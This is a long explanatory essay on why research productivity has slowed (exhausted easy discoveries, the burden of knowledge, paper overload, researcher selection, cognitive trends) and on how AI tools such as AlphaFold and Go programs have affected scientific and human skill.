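A careful count needs a list fixed before anyone looks at the trend. Modis's count does not meet this condition, but Huebner's largely does, because it draws on a book that Bunch and Hellemans compiled for another purpose. Researchers cannot list unforeseen discoveries in advance, but they can commit to a source and a method of extracting events from it. Mathematics is unusual because people publish lists of open problems, so some milestones can be listed in advance.

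The count also needs a stated rule for judging importance that applies equally to every period. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) gives such a rule for patents, based on the kind of wording comparison that Fort and colleagues used to find breakthroughs. Anyone can reapply the rule and get the same list.

The last requirement is to correct for late recognition. Buera and colleagues stop their list at 1999 so that people have had time to write about the innovations on it, but an innovation from 1900 has still had a century longer to gain recognition than one from 1999. A stricter method gives every discovery the same amount of time, as the 25-year rule does for revolutions. For Nobel Prizes, a researcher could count how many discoveries from each decade won within twenty years. Longer waits for the prize would still lower the recent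 figures, so the researcher would also need to estimate how many discoveries were still waiting.

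## Finding the cause of a slowdown, and what AI does to each cause

Research productivity has fallen on many measures, but the measures do not show why. The cause matters for forecasts of AI because it determines whether machines would slow down too. If people have already made the easiest discoveries, machines will also have only the harder ones left. If people slow down because they need longer to train, machines may avoid the problem, since developers can copy a trained model as often as they like. And if scientists already publish more papers than anyone can read, machines that write papers could make the slowdown worse.

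### Running out of easy discoveries

One explanation is that a field has a limited supply of basic discoveries and people make the easiest ones first. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent set this out in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Some subjects have an obvious limit. Once explorers have mapped the continents, for example, nobody can discover them again. Stent thought biology was nearing its limit because biologists had explained heredity and he saw few problems of similar depth left, mainly the origin of life, the development of embryos and the workings of the brain.

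John Horgan extended the argument to all of science in *The End of Science* (1996). He held that evolution, relativity, quantum mechanics and the Big Bang theory are basic and broadly correct, so later scientists can extend and apply them but will not replace them. He expected attempts to go deeper, such as string theory, to produce untestable ideas. His claim is about conceptual revolutions, so new techniques such as gene editing do not count against it.

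If the cause is that a field is running out of easier discoveries, results per researcher should fall even when researchers are as able and well trained as before. Nobody has managed to hold ability and training constant to test this. Total output can't settle the question either, because it can keep rising if research effort grows enough to make up for the added difficulty.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that exhaustion can at best partly explain slowdowns within fields. People have often declared a science nearly complete just before a revolution, as some physicists did in the 1890s. Better instruments also bring harder problems within reach, and new fields open up, such as molecular biology, computer science and climate science.

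Their reply could explain why corn and drug research get harder, but not why research productivity has fallen across the US economy, which includes new industries as well as old ones. If new fields had fully made up for the old, economy-wide research productivity would have held steady. Either new fields open too slowly, or something besides exhaustion is holding research back.

If easy discoveries are running out, progress would slow for machines as well as people, and a machine that searches faster would use up the easy ones sooner. But a problem that defeats people because it has too many cases to check may be easy for a computer. AI therefore brings discoveries within reach that people could not make alone, although nobody knows how many.

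### The burden of knowledge

People are born knowing nothing and learn slowly, while the amount they must learn before they can contribute keeps growing. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower subject, which makes them depend on colleagues. The economist Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of Bloom, Jones and colleagues, calls this the burden of knowledge. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for both responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999:

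- **Team size.** The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, or 35%.
- **Age.** Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors through a public-records website, and for this trend used only those who first appeared between the ages of 25 and 35.
- **Specialisation.** This rose by about 6% per decade, judging by how rarely inventors who worked alone switched technical fields between one patent and the next.

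Jones also compared fields. He estimated how much knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement device patents.

However, inventors were about 29 at their first patent in almost every field, which is odd if some fields take much longer to learn. Jones argues that people choose fields partly for the income, so few would enter one that required years of extra study for the same pay. Instead, people in fields with more to learn master a narrower part of the subject. This is plausible, but he designed his model to explain these ages, so they are not an independent test of it.

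Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011) quotes another of Jones's findings, that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their noted work rose by six years over the twentieth century. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay that disputes the idea, lists two pieces of evidence for it: authors are getting older, and fewer people now contribute to several fields each.

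The harm done by starting later depends on when scientists do their best work. *Publish or Perish*, by Yu, Marschke and colleagues, analysed 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that the quality of a scientist's research declines throughout their career. The decline is easy to miss because more able scientists keep publishing for longer. A late start removes scientists' best years if the decline comes from ageing, but their weaker final years if it comes from time spent in the job.

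The measured changes in starting age and team size are small next to the slowdown. If people start work 0.66 years later each decade, a career that runs from 29 to 65 shortens by about 0.2% a year. Growth in team size adds about 1.2% a year to the number of inventors per patent. Together these come to 1.4% a year, while research productivity in the US economy fell by about 5% a year. The 1.4% may be too high, because an extra name on a patent need not mean extra work, and Fort and colleagues found that firms now get more patents per research dollar. But it leaves out any harm that narrow training does to the ideas themselves.

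Of all the proposed causes, AI seems most likely to remove this one. A model can learn many fields at once, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. People can also use its knowledge instead of spending years acquiring their own. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* quotes a January 2026 New Scientist report that professional mathematicians were "stunned" by the progress amateurs had made with AI tools on long-standing problems.

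*This Time Is Different* (2026), an analysis of 4.8 million publications, found smaller teams on papers involving generative AI, such as language models, than on papers involving older kinds of AI. We would expect this if AI were replacing specialist colleagues. But the study identified papers by words in their titles and abstracts, so it includes many papers *about* ChatGPT, which may need fewer people.

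AI could also leave people less able to do research without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people learned to program. Those who had a language model write solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more.

### Too many papers to read

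Research might also slow down because there is so much of it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that publishing a large number of papers entrenches ideas that are already famous. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by comparing it with well-known work, so they tend to overlook ideas that don't resemble that work. New papers also compete with one another for attention. A good idea can spread from reader to reader through a small field, but when thousands of papers appear at once, none spreads far.

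Chu and Evans tested this with 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The table gives their estimates for fields of different sizes. The third row is the second row multiplied by the number of papers.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a disruption index above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
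| Number of those papers a year | 88 | 360 | 600 |
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | – | under 1 year |

Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations and the less-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, those shares were 16.7% and just over 20%.

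Some of this would happen even if readers behaved the same way in every field. The leading papers in a small field have few citations, so chance changes their ranking every year, while in a large field a lead of hundreds of citations is hard to overturn. Longer reference lists also push the disruption scores towards zero.

The third row is less alarming than the percentages. Larger fields produce more highly disruptive papers, but a field with a hundred times as many papers produces only about seven times as many disruptive ones. If we use papers to measure research effort and disruptive papers to measure results, *λ* in the idea production function is about 0.4, well below the 1 that Bloom and colleagues used in their main results.

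But size may not be the cause. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. They still found an effect of size after controlling for time. Experienced scientists also cited famous papers more when their field was publishing more, which is hard to explain by their training.

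Some new ideas don't need the whole field's attention. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), names CRISPR and deep learning as tools that spread quickly because a single laboratory could test them, an advantage that new theories don't have.

AI could ease crowding or worsen it. Language models can read far more papers than a person, so they could find good ideas that people overlook. But they also make papers easier to write. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which language model use was associated with a 24% to 89% rise in papers per researcher, depending on the field and the author's background.

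### Incentives, and who becomes a researcher

Universities and funders reward scientists for papers and grants because these are easier to count than progress. A scientist who spends years on a risky idea may end up with one paper or none. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of biomedicine in which experiments increasingly clustered around molecules already known to be important. This is good evidence of caution, but it does not show how many discoveries scientists have missed because of it. People also blame large teams for avoiding risk, although the evidence is mixed on whether large teams produce less disruptive work.

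Another possibility is that research has expanded faster than the supply of people who are good at it. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) report that the share of US workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

Ekerdt and Wu inferred that ability from earnings, since nobody had measured it directly. Researchers' pay became more unequal as the profession grew, and people who left research for other work earned less than those who stayed, as we would expect if the least able were the most likely to leave. The result assumes that pay reflects ability, and that ability had a particular distribution before the 1990s, when their detailed data begin. They also cite more direct evidence from a Danish study, which found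 that the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the government expanded PhD places.

Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by graduates' wages. This corrects for a fall in researchers' average ability only if other graduates stay as able as before. If a wider university intake lowers the average ability of all graduates, their wages fall behind too, and the calculation overstates the size of the research workforce.

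A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Together with the 1.4% from later careers and larger teams, that would account for about half of the 5% annual fall in research productivity, and less if the two causes overlap. The rest would have to come from exhaustion, crowding, bad incentives or errors in the measure.

Selection, unlike exhaustion, stops when research's share of the workforce stops growing. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating the two raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, or about half a percentage point a year in a standard model. The forecast rises because attributing less of the past decline to ideas getting harder to find lowers *β* in the steady-state formula.

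This problem does not apply to copies of an AI model, since the millionth is as able as the first. But the copies may all make the same mistakes. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that leading models from four companies made strongly correlated errors in chemistry and physics (correlations above 0.8). A large workforce of similar models could therefore duplicate a lot of work, which would lower *λ* for machines.

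AI also makes it harder for institutions to judge people. Castellacci and colleagues argue that a well-written grant proposal is weaker evidence of a scientist's ability once a model can write it. They also cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference per 2,828 papers in 2023 and one per 277 in early 2026. Reviewers who have to check for invented references have less time to look for good ideas.

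### What AI has done to research so far

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to increase the number of papers without a matching increase in progress. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. If readers' attention limits scientific progress, writing papers faster only adds to the backlog of unread papers.

They also give reasons that hold whatever caused the slowdown. Scientists often misuse AI, and reviews have found machine-learning errors affecting more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Accurate predictions can also lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers made the Earth-centred model of the planets very accurate by adding more and more small circles, and judging by accuracy alone, they had no reason to abandon it.

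The error count is hard to interpret without a similar count for research done without AI. The toll-booth argument is also weaker where checking takes little effort, as in mathematics when a computer can verify a proof.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for a conflict between what benefits individual scientists and what benefits science as a whole. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

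As a group, however, the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how far samples of papers spread out. AI papers spread 4.63% less than others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same ideas separately. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

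The personal benefits of using AI are probably smaller than they look. Hao and colleagues count anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user in their career data, and people who publish a lot have more chances to write one. The gap between AI users and other scientists remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

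The 4.63% narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole did not narrow by that much. Some of the difference may come from AI papers describing similar methods in similar words. Most of the data predate language models, though the few years since show the same pattern.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports the seemingly opposite result that papers using AI are more novel as well as more cited, especially when scientists adapt AI to their own subject. Both findings can be true if each paper combines ideas in an unusual way but the papers together concentrate on a few subjects.

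*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect, though only for one tool. AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, scientists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes. The predictions added little information about proteins whose shapes were already known but a great deal about the rest, so Hill and Stein compared later research on the two groups.

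Before AlphaFold, only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in the study's database had a known shape. After AlphaFold, basic research on the others rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on that 8%, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. This is the opposite of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. A likely reason is that AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, while most AI tools need plenty of existing data.

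The comparison cannot show whether total research increased or scientists switched proteins. The shift was also small compared with the existing imbalance, in which proteins with known shapes had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as proteins without them.

Two expected changes did not happen. Scientists kept determining protein shapes by experiment at the same rate, often using AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point. Early drug research also did not shift towards the newly modelled proteins, although those results are noisy and cover only about three years. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists need to do more basic research before they can use these proteins as drug targets. If so, AI removed one bottleneck, and basic research is now the next one.

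### Whether better AI would lead to bolder research

The effect of AI may change as it improves. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, models this by placing questions along a line, with similar questions close together. The answers drift at random along the line, so people are less certain about questions far from a known answer. Between two known answers a distance *X* apart, the uncertainty (variance) at a distance *d* from the nearer one is

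*σ*² = *d* × (*X* − *d*) / *X*.

Between two known answers a distance *X* apart, an estimate's uncertainty is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals *X*/4. People act on an estimate only if its uncertainty is no more than some limit *q*, so they can use every answer in the gap only if *X* is at most 4*q*. Scientists gain more from discoveries that make more answers usable, but questions far from existing knowledge are harder to investigate.

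In this model, AI perfectly fills gaps between known answers if the gaps are below a certain length, but it cannot go beyond the range of those answers. If doctors know a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, AI can give the effect at 30 but not at 100.

Suppose that without AI, scientists would choose questions three units beyond existing knowledge. If AI can fill gaps of only half a unit, they ignore it. If it can fill gaps of two units, they may choose questions only two units away, so that AI can answer everything in between. If it can fill gaps of five units, they choose questions five units away. Moderately capable AI can therefore make research less novel, while sufficiently capable AI makes it more novel.

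Gans assumes that AI never extends knowledge by itself, which was easier to accept in 2025 than after AI settled famous open problems in mathematics. He also models AI as helping the people who use discoveries but not the scientists who make them.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model companies that use AI in the research itself. Under some conditions, they find the opposite order. At first, AI helps firms combine more distant ideas. As it takes over more research tasks, rivals innovate faster, so each new product has less time to earn money before a better one replaces it. Beyond some point, firms turn to smaller and safer improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster because these improvements come more often, but growth slows if they become small enough.

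Nobody has yet tested either model against data. If both are roughly right, the same advance in AI could make university scientists bolder and companies more cautious.

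## Checking whether human thinking itself has changed

The causes of a slowdown considered so far do not include a change in how well people can think. People can learn better tools for thinking, such as a notation or a concept. Their abilities, as measured by intelligence and school tests, can rise or fall. Human biology can also change, through evolution or deliberate selection. A useful concept can spread within a few years, but biological change takes at least a generation.

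### Tools that people inherit

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People copy one another closely enough to keep an improvement, so the next generation starts from it and can add another. He calls this cumulative culture. Other apes also learn from each other, but they rarely build up techniques that no single animal could have invented.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this accumulation explains human success better than individual intelligence does. In his model, learners copy the most skilled person they know. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or insight. A larger group has more learners, so its best learner is more likely to surpass the person they copied, while a very small group gradually loses skills. Henrich's main example is Tasmania, where people had simpler tools than mainland Australians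 after rising seas cut the island off. Some archaeologists reply that simpler tools may have suited the island. Henrich also assumes that learners can tell who is most skilled, which may not be true in the crowded fields that Chu and Evans studied.

Probability theory shows how much difference one tool can make. Suppose two players stake equal sums on a series of fair rounds but have to stop before either has won the series. How should they divide the money? In 1494 the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli divided it in proportion to the rounds each player had won. Niccolò Tartaglia, one of the first people to solve cubic equations, objected in 1556 that this rule would give everything to a player who led one round to nil in a long game. He doubted that the question had a mathematical answer.

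Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat solved the problem in letters in 1654. They realised that the fair division depends on how many rounds each player still needs. Say player A needs two more and player B needs three. Four more rounds are certain to settle the game, and they can turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely ways. A wins by taking at least two of the four rounds, which happens in

6 (exactly two) + 4 (exactly three) + 1 (all four) = 11 ways.

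A should therefore get 11/16 of the money and B should get 5/16.

Even then, able mathematicians found the reasoning hard. Gilles de Roberval objected that the players might not need all four rounds. Pascal answered that playing on after someone has won cannot change the winner, so counting the extra rounds does not affect the answer. A century later, Jean d'Alembert still put the chance of getting at least one head in two coin tosses at 2/3 instead of the correct 3/4.

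After a few lessons in listing and counting equally likely outcomes, a teenager can now solve Pacioli's problem without being any cleverer than Pacioli. Tools like this also reduce the burden of knowledge, because one general method replaces many special rules. Nobody has measured the size of this reduction. The rising ages and team sizes that Jones found reflect only the burden that remains after it.

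### Whether people also learn how to think

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, arguing that people learn some of the mental mechanisms they think with, as well as facts and methods. Reading is the least controversial example, since writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to read. Heyes thinks people also learn "mindreading", the ability to work out what others believe and want.

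Education Next's *Cognitive Gadgets Theory Might Change Your Mind* describes some of Heyes's evidence. In Samoa, where people consider it improper to talk about mental states, children don't understand that someone can hold a false belief until about age eight, four or five years later than in Europe and North America. Heyes concludes that children learn about the mind by talking about it.

The delay fits her theory, but it does not rule out an inherited ability that needs practice to develop. Children who have learned not to discuss other people's thoughts may also do badly on a test that requires it. Some experiments suggest infants expect people to act on false beliefs long before anyone could have explained this to them, though other laboratories have had trouble repeating the results.

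If Heyes is right, basic ways of thinking could improve or deteriorate within a few generations. The probability example does not depend on her theory, because everyone agrees that people learn mathematics.

### The Flynn effect

Publishers of intelligence tests set the average score at 100 each time they update a test, so a rise in ability shows up only when people take an older version. According to Reason, the political scientist James Flynn found that Americans' scores rose by 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points per decade. Two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* also found a gain of about 3 points per decade over the past century. This rise is called the Flynn effect.

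Taken literally, the Flynn effect would mean that the average person a century ago would score about 70 today, which is near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn rejected that reading and argued that much of the rise came from the spread of a thinking tool, the habit of sorting things into abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns credit on the test is that both are mammals.

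The mixed pattern of gains partly supports him. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports gains in abstract reasoning and vocabulary but declines in rote calculation and spatial ability. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever causes this general mental ability. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* (2024) reports that this tendency has weakened, perhaps because people's abilities have become more specialised. If it has weakened, a single score describes a person less well than it used to, which makes generations harder to compare.

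### The reversal in Norway

More recently, scores have fallen in several countries. Norway has some of the best data because its army tests most young men. Their average rose from 99.5 for those born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell back to about 99.5 for those born in 1991.

Some researchers suspected that less able parents were having more children. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Suppose half of all boys come from families whose sons average 110, and half from families whose sons average 90. If the second group's share rises to 60%, the national average falls from 100 to 98, but younger brothers still score as well as older ones. If schools or leisure have changed for the worse instead, younger brothers score lower than their older brothers.

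Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall within families, so a changing mix of parents cannot explain them. But the size of the fall within families depended on the method. According to their plain-language account, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), a first comparison that allowed for birth order showed a much smaller fall within families than between them. An exact match appeared only in families whose first two children were boys, and only after three further, reasonable adjustments. These allowed for high scorers' brothers tending to score closer to average, for changes in the effect of birth order, and for a growing number of missing scores among men whose brothers scored low.

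Comparing brothers cannot rule out a change in the test, because brothers take it in different years. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (2025) describes the test as unchanged since 1954. But Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, note that the army switched the arithmetic part to multiple choice in the 1990s, when men born after 1975 began to take the test. Multiple choice usually makes questions easier, so the switch may have hidden part of a decline, and it makes the trend harder to interpret.

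Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) analysed the parts of the test separately and found that the decline came mainly from the word and number questions. They attribute it to specific skills rather than general mental ability. If they are right, young Norwegian men got worse at vocabulary and arithmetic but did not necessarily become less intelligent.

In any case, the reversal came too late to explain most of the fall in research productivity. That fall goes back to the 1930s in the United States, where test scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the time since.

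### Pupils and adults since 2012

School results have fallen too. In 2025, 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took PISA, the test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and about 7 in science, the OECD (2026) reports. It equates the fall in reading to about one and a half years of learning and the fall in mathematics to just over one year. The conversion is rough, because pupils gain about 20 points a year on average but only 10 in some countries and 25 in others.

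Pupils may also be trying less hard. In the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, pupils in most countries reported putting less effort into the test than in 2018. More of them answered quickly and wrongly, and reading scores fell most on questions with long texts. The OECD's checks suggest that the decline is real and not caused by a flaw in the test. But because the test has no consequences for pupils, it measures their willingness to concentrate as well as their ability, both of which research requires.

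Reading scores peaked around 2012, a decade before chatbots became common, so AI did not start the decline. By 2025, 46% of pupils in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Pupils who said they did not use AI to draft their writing assignments scored higher than those who said they did. This could mean that AI harms learning or that weaker pupils are more likely to use it.

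Adults' results are more mixed. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares 27 countries and economies that tested people aged 16 to 65 in 2023 and, in most cases, about 11 years earlier. Literacy rose in 2, fell in 11 and did not change significantly in 14. Numeracy rose in 8, fell in 7 and stayed about the same in 12.

Among adults with a tertiary education, literacy fell in 13 countries and rose only in Finland. This doesn't necessarily mean that graduates lost skills, because a wider university intake can also lower the average among graduates, as it did among researchers in Ekerdt and Wu's estimates.

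### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go provide the clearest record of people learning from a machine that is better than they are. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. It uses another superhuman program, KataGo, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's best move. A smaller difference counts as a better decision.

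Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody in their records had played before. This move had tended to come later and later over the decades, because players had already tried more and more openings. After 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

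The table shows how the quality of these new moves changed, using estimates from Shin and colleagues' statistical model. Zero represents the quality of all other moves before AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as other moves. This greatly narrowed the gap between them, but new moves were still slightly worse on average.

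The evidence suggests that players did more than memorise the program's choices. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though the sequence is new by move 21 in 99% of games. Players also responded better when an opponent made a move the program would not have made.

A natural experiment makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also describes a study in which younger players gained much more than older ones, and the overall gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Human play therefore jumped once and did not keep improving at a faster rate.

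*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes a steep rise since 2017 in how often Go players choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. Their openings had not appeared in earlier human games, but many of the ideas behind them came from software.

Humans are still far weaker at go than AlphaGo Zero. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, and no human has passed 3,900 on that scale. The standard Elo formula implies that a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

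Go and chess are well suited to learning from machines because software can evaluate each move within seconds, and players then have to compete without it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for chess concepts that people could learn from a program. Scientists may wait years to find out whether an idea was good, and they can keep using AI while they work. Forecasters who compare machines with people also have to decide whether the human baseline should include what people learn from machines.

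### Losing skills to AI

People who can always rely on AI may lose skills instead of gaining them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics began using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after.

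A drop of that size among about 1,400 patients is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The study also cannot show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had just become less attentive when the AI was off.

Randomised trials give better evidence about learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4, a 2023 language model. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A second group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers. Compared with students without AI, this group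 did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard. The 194 students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tests were given right after the lessons, so they do not show how much students remembered later.

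These trials, like the programming experiments that Castellacci and colleagues describe, suggest that AI's effect on human skill depends largely on whether the learner still has to do the thinking. None of the trials lasted long enough to show what happens over a scientist's education or career.

### Biological change

Evolution is too slow to explain a slowdown that began less than a century ago. The archaeologist Högberg argues in *Becoming human in the age of AI* that human thinking has always changed along with technology, and he rejects the idea that people have a fixed "Stone Age brain". But the genetic and archaeological research he cites suggests that human attention reached its modern range about 100,000 years ago. Recent changes in thinking are more likely to come from learning than from inherited changes to the brain.

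Differences in family size could change a population faster, but the evidence conflicts. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* quotes a review which concluded that people with lower ability were increasingly having more children than others in modern Western societies. It also cites a study which found that Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children if their test scores were higher. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same among Norwegian men.

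Parents could also choose among embryos. A clinic would create several by in vitro fertilisation, use their DNA to predict test scores and implant the one with the highest prediction. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = *i* × *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos, a measure of how much they vary. The number *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo is likely to be above the average, and it rises slowly with the number of embryos. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom set *s* at 7.5 IQ points:

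| Embryos to choose from | *i* | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |

Their value for *s* assumes far better genetic prediction than anyone had in 2014. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with realistic predictions and numbers of embryos. Better prediction would help more than extra embryos, because doubling *s* doubles the gain, while going from 10 embryos to 100 raises it by less than two thirds.

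Any effect on research would also take decades to appear. Jones found that inventors receive their first patent at about 29, so a child conceived in 2026 would typically reach that age in the mid-2050s. The effect on the whole population would be small unless a large share of parents used the procedure.

### Average scores and the people who make discoveries

If Price was right that a small minority of scientists produces most of the important work, the average person's score is a poor guide to the pace of discovery. The number of people with exceptional ability matters more, and it depends on the spread of scores as well as the average. The table is based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, and its threshold of 145 is arbitrary.

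| Average score | Standard deviation | People above 145, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 1,350 |
| 97 | 15 | 690 |
| 97 | 16 | 1,350 |

A three-point fall in the average halves the number of people above the threshold if the standard deviation stays the same, but if the standard deviation also rises by one point, the number does not change.

The spread of scores seems to have widened in recent years. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of low performers in PISA rose by 10 percentage points in reading and 9 in mathematics, while the share of top performers fell by only about 2 points in each. In science, the share of top performers did not change. Among adults, the lowest-scoring 10% got worse at literacy in most countries while the top 10% improved, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024).

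Even these figures are too broad to show a change among the people who make important discoveries. About 7% of pupils count as top performers in PISA science, far more than will ever make such a discovery. Tests of whole populations also measure the highest scorers poorly. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that the figure puzzles in the Norwegian army's test are imprecise at the top of the scale and may have a ceiling, so a change among the most able men could go unnoticed.

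The number of discoverers also depends on how many talented people get the chance to do research. When a country sends more children to school, its average test score may fall because the new pupils have had fewer advantages, even as it finds talent it used to miss. To allow for this, the OECD tracks the best-performing quarter of all 15-year-olds, including those not in school. In Paraguay, where enrolment has grown strongly, average reading scores fell by 23 points per decade, but the minimum score in that top quarter held steady in reading and rose in science and mathematics.

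## Choosing which human to compare machines with

Whether a machine has reached human level depends on which human it is compared with, and that human's ability can change. Many forecasts of AGI treat human ability as constant. This is nearly true of unaided people, whose average intelligence scores have changed by only about 3 points per decade. It is much less true of people whose tools are improving quickly, such as an engineer who can do more whenever their AI assistant improves.

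### Where forecasts hold human ability constant

The assumption is often part of a definition. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". Its survey form defines this as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (AI Impacts, 2022). The group told respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as serving on a jury.

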